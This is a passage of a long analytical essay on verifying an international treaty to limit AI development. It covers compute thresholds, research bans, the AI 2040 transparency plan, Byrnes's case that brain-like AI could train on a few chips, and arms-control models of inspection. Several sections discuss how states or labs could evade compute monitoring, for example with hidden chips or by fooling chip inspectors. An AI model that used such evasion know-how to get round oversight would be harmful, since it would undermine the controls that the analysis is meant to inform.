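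A more serious problem is that Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each contributed. If the few most valuable ones needed large experiments, a cap that allowed half of the innovations he listed might still prevent most of the progress. There is some evidence for this. Hoffmann and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs for the Chinchilla result, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the expense of such runs is one reason it came only in 2022. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that many other gains grow with the size of the run. Researchers with few chips could therefore easily underrate them. In the theoretical model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of task that AI can complete.

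So chip limits probably slow research by more than Barnett's count suggests, but nobody has shown that they would stop it. The transformer is a counterexample to the idea that they would, because it was one of the most valuable innovations on the list and took among the least compute to develop.

### What a partial restriction would be worth

A research ban doesn't have to work perfectly to be useful. Let s be the share of today's rate of progress that survives the restrictions. With compute needs falling threefold a year at full speed, the time until 10^22 FLOP can do what 10^24 does now is:

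t = ln 100 / (s × ln 3) ≈ 4.2 / s years

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute team guesses that progress would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped work on frontier AI. The table compares that guess with the effect of the treaty's chip limits. The comparison rests on the crude assumption that all innovations contribute equally to progress and that chip limits block a third of them.

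| Restriction | Share of progress that survives | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Chip limits only | 2/3 | 2.1-fold | 6.3 |
| Top 500 researchers stop | 1/3 | 1.4-fold | 12.6 |

Chip limits make the thresholds last about two years longer, while removing the leading researchers makes them last more than eight years longer. The second figure is based on what the team calls a gut estimate, and a single algorithmic advance as large as the transformer would cut several years from it.

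Limits on research also matter because inspectors will not find every chip. The team member who wrote the post guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected. Even 10,000 of them in one place could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in three days. The treaty's thresholds would do little to constrain a state with that many hidden chips, and its main obstacle would be having only today's methods.

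### Can anyone define and detect forbidden research?

Barnett's results strengthen the case for restricting research, but they also show why a ban would be hard to enforce. An experiment that needs only a few chips for a few hours leaves almost nothing for an inspector to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large efforts, but concede that a project on a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

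The Machine Intelligence Research Institute team admits that it does not yet have a working definition of restricted research. FlashAttention, one of Barnett's 36 innovations, shows why defining it is difficult. It rearranges a calculation so that chips do it faster, which makes a model cheaper to train and to run. A company that serves an existing chatbot would have lawful reasons to want such improvements, but the notes to the draft would restrict better algorithms for both running and training models. Research on applications raises the same problem, because a new way to train a warehouse robot might also work on a language model.

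Governments have restricted knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. AI knowledge would be harder to restrict because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, it is already spread across private companies, and much of it is public.

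A ban could slow research even if inspectors missed many violations. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that most researchers don't want to break the law, and that the few who do would have to work without funding or respectable colleagues. This argument is plausible for private researchers but weaker for scientists whose government secretly orders them to continue, since they would have money, colleagues and legal protection.

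The treaty relies on interviews, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to catch such a government, and each has a weakness. A researcher's own state may oversee the interview, so the researcher may be afraid to talk. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. Either country could block an inspection of its own laboratories, although refusing would make the other suspicious. Whistleblowers are probably the best hope of exposing a secret project, because it needs skilled people, and some of them may fear what they are building.

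One reader of the team's post asked what would stop a drug cartel from hiring researchers who had lost their jobs. The team replied that governments would crack down on chip smuggling, as they do with weapons materials, and that few people have the skills. It agreed that the problem was real.

These measures would intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers, and propose safeguards such as narrow legal authority and control by several countries. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a handful of people could end up controlling superintelligence. That argument will persuade readers who already expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it will see a certain loss of freedom to guard against a danger that may never arise.

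### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and employment records are useful only while people do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI by themselves, and they based the treaty on that judgment. The treaty bans new training but lets companies keep running their existing models. If those models can do AI research, running them becomes a way around the ban.

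The judgment is less reliable now that OpenAI uses AI to accelerate its own research, even if Google has seen no significant speed-up overall. A treaty signed today would have to account for models considerably more capable than those of 2025.

Inspectors would then need to know what existing models are used for, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues think use is much harder to check than training and would require more invasive measures. A developer can copy a model that does AI research as easily as any other file, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Companies already scan conversations for attempts to build biological weapons, but a request to make a program run faster looks harmless, even when the program trains AI.

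Automated research might also speed up progress so much that the thresholds would become useless almost immediately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better systems within months, even without more chips. It argues that developers could plausibly find ways around two obstacles: a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new model can take months.

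AI systems that do research need chips to think as well as to run experiments, whereas human researchers can think without a data center. Once AI does most of the research, a treaty could restrict that research partly by controlling what chips are used for, and would depend less on watching people. Inspectors would need tools that can distinguish research from other uses of a model. IFP, a think tank, has proposed that the US government and industry form a consortium to build and deploy verification technology, which suggests that much of this work remains to be done.

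### Plan A: publish the research instead

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes nearly the opposite policy on secrecy. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for its 2025 forecast *AI 2027*. The scenario, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, describes how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the first principle is buying time and the second is "total research transparency".

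In the scenario, the United States and China audit each other's data centers and jointly limit how fast algorithms improve. They try to get most progress from larger training runs, which auditors can see. They may ban a line of research that looks dangerous, but they publish almost everything else, including code and experimental results. They keep the finished models under guard.

*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, compares this policy with three others. It offers very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak out under each:

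| Policy | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Publish nearly all research | 67% |
| Keep research inside a security boundary and release edited reports | 47% |
| Confine researchers to the site and let no information out | 14% |
| Ban research that needs a lot of compute | No new algorithms to leak |

The last policy is close to MIRI's, and in the scenario it is in force for about six months in 2029. The supplement argues for publication instead, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. Publication would let outside scientists check companies' safety claims, and companies would have less reason to race for a new method if rivals would see it immediately. Published methods will also reach secret projects, so the plan's main defense is to discourage companies from inventing dangerous methods at all.

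Publishing research would also make it less important to define exactly which research is forbidden. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a researcher at METR, which evaluates the risks of AI models, argues that rules would not have to cover every borderline case if competitors and academics could see the work and object. The researcher calls checking compliance under such a system almost trivial. But companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The researcher thinks governments are more likely to settle for outside auditors with limited access.

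Open research gives inspectors one clear advantage, because they would always know the best published method and therefore roughly how much compute a forbidden model requires. But a cheater would know it too, and would need fewer chips every year. Publication also reveals nothing about research at a secret site. To detect that research, the project's list of further work for *Plan A* includes technologies such as lie detectors and AI auditors that can examine private records without exposing them.

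In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that the plan could make the problem worse, because free publication could let someone discover a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. The commenter wanted legal limits on publishing and teaching, like those for nuclear weapons. The project replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if the United States and China shared a secret method that needed few chips, each could use it without the other's knowledge. Secrecy might keep the method from terrorists, but it would not help the two governments verify each other's promises.

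A third commenter would let algorithm research continue but restrict the chip supply much more severely, which they thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Barnett's results suggest that estimate is optimistic, unless the most valuable research needs large experiments.

Plan A does not assume that control over research can last forever. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says that once researchers can train a dangerous AI on university-grade hardware, no agreement between states that distrust each other will be possible, because anyone could hide a few computers. Stopping technical progress completely might require measures that look authoritarian. An agreement might delay dangerous AI by a decade or two, and he would rather use that time to make AI safe before the agreement fails.

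## The case that a new kind of AI would escape compute monitoring

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as a human brain does, also expects compute monitoring to fail eventually, but he thinks the failure could come with almost no warning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, that a different kind of AI will, and that its inventors will need very little compute.

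If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of companies, groups and individuals could train a superintelligence once the method was known. He thinks governments would then gain only a little from knowing where every giant data center is and what code it runs. He doesn't expect limits on research to help either, because he thinks the decisive work will be small experiments that researchers publish freely. He considers regulating those experiments so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time.

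### The argument from the brain

Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that such a method exists. He describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm that is repeated across about 100 million similar units and starts with almost no knowledge. Its design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees split. Yet humans used the same brain to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works.

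According to Byrnes, language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, so they improve quickly until they reach what people already know and then struggle to go further. Children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained without grammatical text would not invent grammar. Byrnes also points out that people can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from a more intelligent being. In 2025 he expected that language models would never manage this, whatever developers added to them.

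Byrnes guesses that a team would need at most about 30 person-years, spread over two years or less, to get from the first results that impress anyone to superintelligence. The forecast *AI 2027* puts the same stretch at millions of person-years. Byrnes reasons that a system that cannot simply copy people has to work out language and ideas for itself, and that few obstacles remain once it can. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but going far beyond that took little extra work.

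An inspector could not rely on seeing an early version on sale, because the developers would need little money and their engineers would achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product.

The brain is good evidence that there is something left to discover, but much weaker evidence of when anyone will discover it. Byrnes concedes that very valuable inventions seldom arrive many years after they became possible. One of his exceptions is wheels on suitcases, but nobody was spending billions of dollars to invent those, as companies are now doing with AI.

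### How much compute would it need?

Byrnes guesses the new kind of AI could learn from scratch on about one gaming chip, with a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. He expects researchers would in practice use about ten H100s, which would cost roughly $300,000 at 2025 prices and finish a run of that size in about two months.

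The inspectors Shavit proposes would be unlikely to find ten particular chips by sampling. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the ten, they would have to examine about a quarter of the world's stock, or more than five million chips. Their list of chips to inspect would also exclude gaming chips.

The estimate comes from an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), in which Byrnes asks how much computation a brain does. He starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who counted the electrical signals, or spikes, that cross the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons:

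FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

Byrnes estimates that imitating the brain's neurons would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, assuming 10^14 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second at each, and one FLOP per spike. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming chip of the time, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second. He thinks the requirement is lower than his estimate because a program could use the brain's method without imitating its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

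Carlsmith was more cautious. He allowed up to 10^15 spikes per second in the whole brain and up to 100 FLOP for each, so his range reaches 10^17 FLOP per second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. The forecasting site Metaculus had a still higher median in early 2023. Suppose that training takes as much computation as a brain does in its first 20 years. The choice of estimate then decides whether inspectors could find the run:

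| Estimate | FLOP per second | FLOP in 20 years | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10^14 | 6 × 10^22 | 20 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 20,000 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^26 | 60,000 |

Twenty H100s are only slightly more than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored. A site with twenty thousand would draw about 28 MW, and compute monitoring is meant to catch sites of that class. So someone could accept everything Byrnes says about the brain and still think that compute monitoring will work.

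Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one such gaming computer could run a human-level AI at human speed. His biggest doubt was that researchers might miss one of the brain's tricks and use more computing power to make up for it. Another researcher, Jacob Cannell, told him that training would take about 1,000 gaming chips because of the memory it needs. In 2024 Byrnes raised his estimate of the information a brain stores from 10 gigabytes to 100, more than an RTX 4090 can hold, but he stood by his conclusion. A thousand gaming chips would be illegal under the draft treaty, but they would need less than a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary building.

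Byrnes also argues that the compute needed for training matters less for governance than it seems. By one extrapolation from language models, training a human-level AI might take several hundred million times as much compute as running it for a year, in which case only a few closely watched companies could do it. But Byrnes argues that the finished model would leak sooner or later, and that many people could then modify it cheaply. He cares more about the compute needed to run the model, since regulation looks much more plausible if that takes thousands of high-end chips than if it takes one gaming computer. This reasoning assumes that somebody has already trained the model. Training compute matters a great deal for a treaty that forbids training it, because a model that nobody can train in secret cannot leak.

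### Expecting new ideas is not the same as expecting small computers

Other prominent researchers also think AI needs new ideas, but not all of them support Byrnes's case. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*) that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, that the next five years were an age of scaling, and that research is now back, "just with big computers."

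Sutskever argues that current models generalize far worse than people do. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have helped by giving humans good eyesight, but it can hardly have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which people also learn well. He infers that humans have a better way of learning, and expects AI that learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years. He later clarified that scaling will keep improving models but that something important will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

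The new AI may still need a lot of compute. Sutskever thinks researchers can test an idea with little compute, as Barnett's count suggests. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that began the deep learning boom in 2012, took only two chips. But he told Patel that much more compute helps in building the best possible system. He also said neurons might compute more than people think, which would push the true figure toward the lower rows of the table.

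In July 2026, Sutskever's company, SSI, announced that its research was now "worth scaling" and that an investment from Nvidia would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The best-known laboratory looking for a new method will therefore soon be easier for inspectors to notice. This fits the history of language models, where most of the efficiency gains traced in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) came from methods that help mainly in large training runs.

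Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI. *Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance*, a forum post from late 2024, suggests that if he is right, governments could permit language models and ban everything else. Inspectors would then have to identify what kind of AI a chip is running, as well as measure how much computing it does.

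### What inspectors could see of open-ended research

Outsiders can usually find out who is looking for a new method, but they have a much harder time finding out whether the search has succeeded. The company Safe Superintelligence is an example.

Investors had put about $7 billion into the company before the Nvidia deal, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). An inspector can tell from such figures that serious people believe in the research and roughly how many chips the company could buy, but not what method it is using. An inspector who relied on them would also miss the kind of project Byrnes describes, which could pay for its hardware out of a university grant.

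Staff lists are a little more informative. Only 33 people named the company as their employer on LinkedIn, and an inspector who knew their past work could guess what they were trying. But if Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years is right, a team of 33 could get from the first impressive result to superintelligence in about eleven months. Departures are ambiguous too. When one of the founders left for Meta in 2025, some people took it as a sign that the company had made no breakthrough. Sutskever said that Meta had tried to buy the company and that his colleague had accepted the money.

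Published papers would be the best guide to new ideas, and Byrnes thinks the most dangerous research is appearing in the open. But he expects that shortly before superintelligence the crucial method will look like an obscure specialty with a few enthusiasts and a few niche uses, so inspectors would struggle to pick it out from everything else in the field. A laboratory that believes it has found something may also stop publishing. 机器之心 noted in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (August 2026) that Safe Superintelligence had released no research in two years and that its website held little more than a mission statement and a jobs page. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions about the missing principle but could not discuss them freely. Such silence might alert an inspector, but companies that are only protecting trade secrets also keep quiet.

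Experiments leave traces on chips, so inspectors could in theory look there for unfamiliar methods. *Chinese room AI* proposes a contest to test how well this works. One team would write a program to identify the AI algorithm on a chip, with only limited access to the chip, and another team would try to fool the program. The post concedes that a cheater might avoid specialized chips and accept the loss of speed. Inspectors would also have to know what to look for. Their program might recognize a language model, but it probably couldn't distinguish a new kind of AI from any other unknown program.

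Nvidia saw much more of the company's work than any of these methods would reveal. 智东西 reports that Nvidia agreed to invest after examining the company's highly confidential research in depth. So a secretive laboratory will show its work to an outsider who offers enough chips and money. Inspectors from a rival state would offer neither, and the laboratory would have good reason to fear that they would take its ideas back to their own country.

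In late August 2026 the technology press reported many rumors that SSI was about to release its first model, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) still called the product mysterious. If investors' gossip was the best information available about such a famous company, inspectors should not expect to learn more about an unknown group of ten people.

### Would the first version be small?

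Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the main reply to Byrnes in the comments on his post. Greenblatt argues that somebody will have an inefficient version of the new AI, which will work only on a very large cluster, before anyone has an efficient one. He expects a system that automates much of AI research to appear on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers would probably also combine the new method with language models, which would make progress more gradual. Even AlphaZero supports Byrnes's argument less than it seems to, since Greenblatt estimates that such a program needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

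Byrnes had answered part of this in 2023. People tinker far more on small computers than on large ones, so a startup or a university group might well find the method first. It might then prefer to reach human level on the machines it has rather than adapt the method to a giant cluster. He later argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that machine-learning researchers tend to get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start on a problem. If so, the inefficient stage would be brief.

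Greenblatt's account seems more likely while large clusters are available, because a company that owns 100,000 chips and has a promising idea will surely try it on them. If a treaty bans large training runs, however, nobody can legally build the big, inefficient version, and researchers have to keep improving the method on small machines. The ban would delay the new AI, perhaps by years, but it would also remove the early warning that Greenblatt counts on. The first working version might then fit under the threshold.

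Inspectors might still notice the AI in use. A state that wanted a million human-level AI workers would need about 250,000 H100s and 350 MW of power, using Byrnes's figure of 10^14 FLOP per second for each copy. A government that fears falling behind a rival economically or militarily could therefore get some reassurance from counting chips. Byrnes is more worried about what one or a few copies could do, such as designing and releasing a deadly pandemic, and counting chips would not rule that out.

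### Evidence for and against

Progress since Byrnes wrote has come largely from language models rather than a new kind of AI. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's general capability index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) confirmed an acceleration on three of four measures, which came from reasoning models, and these are also language models. This progress counts against the view that language models would stall. It counts less against Byrnes's argument, which requires only that language models fall short of superintelligence and that something else reaches it. But it makes language models more likely to become dangerous first, in which case compute monitoring would be worth having even if Byrnes is right about what comes later.

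Language models might also find the new method themselves. Byrnes doubted this in 2025 and compared them to ordinary programming tools, but that comparison is much less convincing now that OpenAI uses AI to speed up its own research. He also wasn't sure it mattered who made the discovery. It matters to inspectors because AI could run many more small experiments than a few academics could, which might make the search much shorter.

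A working demonstration would be the strongest evidence for Byrnes's case. If a small team trained a system from scratch on a few chips, without a large body of human text, and it learned a language or solved problems that language models could not, governments would have to assume that counting chips was becoming less useful for monitoring AI. A theory of the cortex that worked as a practical program would also support his case. His case would be much weaker if a language model founded a company and grew it to a billion dollars in revenue without human help, or if the next few important methods all first showed impressive results on large clusters. By his own account, though, the demonstration might come less than two years before superintelligence, leaving very little time to renegotiate a treaty.

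Safe Superintelligence may provide some evidence sooner. If its method does something new only after the tenfold increase in compute, that will support Greenblatt's view. If the method already worked on the company's earlier computers, inspectors will have more reason to worry about laboratories they don't know about.

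## The case that secrecy and incentives matter more than technical predictability

Inspectors who know exactly what to look for still need a state's permission to inspect, and the state may refuse even if it has no violation to hide. Some scholars of arms control therefore think an agreement depends less on how well anyone understands the technology than on what each side would reveal by allowing inspections.

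Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on weapons when they could negotiate the same outcome at lower cost. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access. But inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. This creates a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement has to reveal enough to assure one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no level of access does both.

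### The logic of the model

Coe and Vaynman model an arming state, which could build weapons in secret, and a monitoring state, which wants to prevent that. In each period the arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in a secret program, which has some chance of succeeding before the next period. If the program succeeds, everyone finds out, because the arming state wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the monitoring state may detect it, and inspectors make detection more likely.

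Under a deal, the monitoring state offers better terms on whatever the two are disputing and withdraws them if it discovers a program. The arming state complies if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain. Leaving aside the discount both states apply to future payoffs, the condition is:

(p + (1 − p) × d) × R ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret program succeeds in one period, and d is the chance that the monitoring state detects a program that has not yet succeeded. R is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is what one period of the program costs.

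If, for illustration, R is 20, G is 100, k is 1 and p is 10%, a period of cheating brings an expected gain of 10 − 1 = 9. The arming state will then comply only if cheating carries at least a 45% chance of losing the reward of 20. Cheating would succeed, and so be exposed, 10% of the time, so d must be at least 39% to bring the total chance of exposure to 45%.

If the monitoring state can reach a 39% chance of detection with satellites and signals intelligence, which specialists call national technical means, it needs no inspectors. Otherwise the arming state has to give inspectors access, but what they learn must not help the monitoring state so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If the arming state can safely allow a detection chance of up to 60%, any level of access that gives between 39% and 60% will support a deal. If the safe maximum is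 only 30%, there will be no deal, even though both states would gain from one.

Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off, some deal is always possible, however quickly the arming state could build the weapon, because that state could admit as many inspectors as necessary at no risk. In their model, then, a dangerous or fast-moving technology rules out agreement only by requiring more access than a state can safely give.

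The assumption that success exposes a secret program fits missiles better than AI, because a government that had secretly trained a powerful model might use it quietly instead of announcing it. In that case, the required chance of detection in the example would rise from 39% to 45%.

### Iraq's refusal

Iraq's dispute with the United States after the 1991 Gulf War shows how a state can refuse inspection even when it has little to hide. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programs and protecting him. Meanwhile, the United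 States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A clearer technical picture would not have solved this problem, because inspectors already knew how states build such weapons. They lacked access that Saddam could grant and still survive. Iraq is an extreme case, since few governments negotiate with a state that is trying to overthrow them. But Coe and Vaynman find milder forms of the same fear in the arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War.

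### Technologies with military and civilian uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tries to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. It points out that nearly all technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements succeed.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that it matters how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian one. That depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how fast the state could convert civilian equipment for war. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need more access. It also matters how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration. Inspecting a technology with many uses is likely to expose secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

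They tested this on 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves in modern times:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of checks | Warships: agreements that relied on intelligence or limited inspection |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones and cyber weapons: no agreements |

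Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Nuclear technology avoids the dead zone because it has few uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their civilian nuclear program, but they did not mention risks to other military secrets. They also thought inspections would help by showing Soviet leaders that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving them less reason to attack.

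Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because only the code would show whether a system was military, and states would refuse to reveal code that they also used in other weapons and in commercial products. They expect this problem to remain even as states become more certain about what AI can do. If they are right, a predictable route to advanced AI will not make verification much easier.

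Their evidence is less direct than their conclusion suggests. They left out both the means of production and components such as microprocessors, so the 24 technologies did not include data centers full of AI chips. They were also considering controls on military AI, whereas most proposals for verifying AI limits would restrict large training runs whatever their purpose.

### What inspectors would learn in a data center

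If a limit covers all large training runs, inspectors don't have to tell military AI from civilian AI. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers had a similar option between the world wars. Inspectors could not reliably tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but governments could have banned the manufacture of all mechanized vehicles. That ban would have been far easier to verify, but it would have meant giving up cars and trucks. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the same trade-off, since it would prohibit a company from training a large model for medicine as well as a state from training one for war.

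Inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted computing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI clusters between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where the same tank may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The clusters are easy to spot, but a single one may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programs.

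To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask for the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are and what the training consists of. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, says inspectors could also learn from the answers how fast the state could mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process.

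A treaty could reduce these risks by limiting inspection to commercial sites. According to Coe and Vaynman, the nuclear deal with Iran worked roughly this way: inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. The exemption was tolerable because Iran could not make a bomb without uranium or plutonium from the kinds of plants that inspectors watched. But a military data center with enough chips could carry out an entire forbidden AI run, so an AI treaty could not safely exempt military sites.

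### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that in AI these problems make one another worse. He considers a fairly modest agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers, and let monitors follow the run. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if it found a discrepancy.

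The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was about to train, without capping either side's progress. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but more plausible while the two countries keep competing.

If one side worries about spying, it might limit the data it hands over. The other side would then be less sure that the first is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home would cite this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard would require more intrusive monitoring, which would make the first side worry more about spying.

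AI could speed this up, because software that finds a hidden training run in large sets of records can also find things the records were never meant to show. An analyst might use brief reports of chip use to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or use a pattern of failures to estimate how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival could extract from the same data in five years with better AI. Better monitoring tools might therefore make a state less willing to agree to inspection.

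How much certainty is enough is a political choice that better instruments cannot settle. In 1963, for example, Washington wanted seven inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Moscow offered three. Daley expects similar disputes over how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to catch, and how fast. Some objections to a verification scheme will identify real flaws, but others will come from people who want no agreement and can present any conceivable evasion as proof that verification is impossible.

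Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that reveals whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and to let the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. He also wants experts from both sides to test evasion methods together before negotiating positions harden. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, similarly draws on nuclear experience to advise against planning around the worst case and to recommend starting the technical work even while an agreement seems unlikely.

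The loop is plausible, but Daley does not show that it must keep going. The United States and the Soviet Union escaped a similar one when they negotiated a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. The two sides later agreed on far less access, which included the use of a sensor that could recognize a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing details of other missiles, and they signed the treaty in 1987. Each side accepted more uncertainty in exchange for more security. But they did not have to worry that inspectors could learn much more from the same sensor readings a few years later.

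### How a known recipe could make agreement harder

A known method for building advanced AI makes a violation faster as well as cheaper. Coe and Vaynman observe that a state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring than a less skilled one, because its secret program is likely to succeed sooner. They don't discuss AI, but the same reasoning should apply to a state that already knows how to train a forbidden model.

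The table returns to the invented numbers and treats each period as a month. It changes only how fast a secret program succeeds.

| Chance of success each month | Average time to success | Monthly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | 16% |
| 10% | 10 months | 39% |
| 15% | 7 months | 65% |
| 20% | 5 months | 94% |

If the inspected state can safely allow at most a 60% chance of detection, a deal is possible when the program takes ten months and impossible when it takes seven. The table probably exaggerates the effect of program length, because in the full model the rewards and punishments would also change with the program's speed.

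The faster a state could build a weapon, the less inspection it can safely allow. A state that could finish a weapon quickly also has more to gain by expelling the inspectors and racing to build it, so the other side must offer it more to stay in the agreement. That leaves the other side with less, which gives it more reason to exploit what its inspectors have learned.

Breakout time is how long a state needs to build what an agreement forbids, once it decides to leave or break the agreement. If the method for building advanced AI is already known, breakout time is little more than the length of the training run. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and a government could take over a commercial site of that size without building anything. If the state first had to spend a year looking for a method, other governments would have about thirteen months to respond.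 Late detection, which Daley also warns about, matters most when the method is already known.

Predictability may also weaken the leading state's reasons to sign an agreement. Daley thinks that an agreement to exchange warnings is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. A state that expects its lead to become permanent and decisive would lose by giving warning. If AI ability reliably grows with compute, the state with the most chips can expect to stay ahead. It can't be so confident if the next advance depends on an idea that anyone might have, so it might accept limits as insurance.

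Political uncertainty seems to have helped arms control before. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that agreements can become possible when a leadership transition or social unrest makes a rival's future uncertain. Uncertainty about technology may work differently. Vaynman and Volpe describe a common view that states keep arming when they don't know what a technology will do, as a hedge against a rival's breakthrough. They doubt that this explains much, since states can write flexible agreements and have also failed to limit weapons they understood well.

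### What a known recipe gives negotiators

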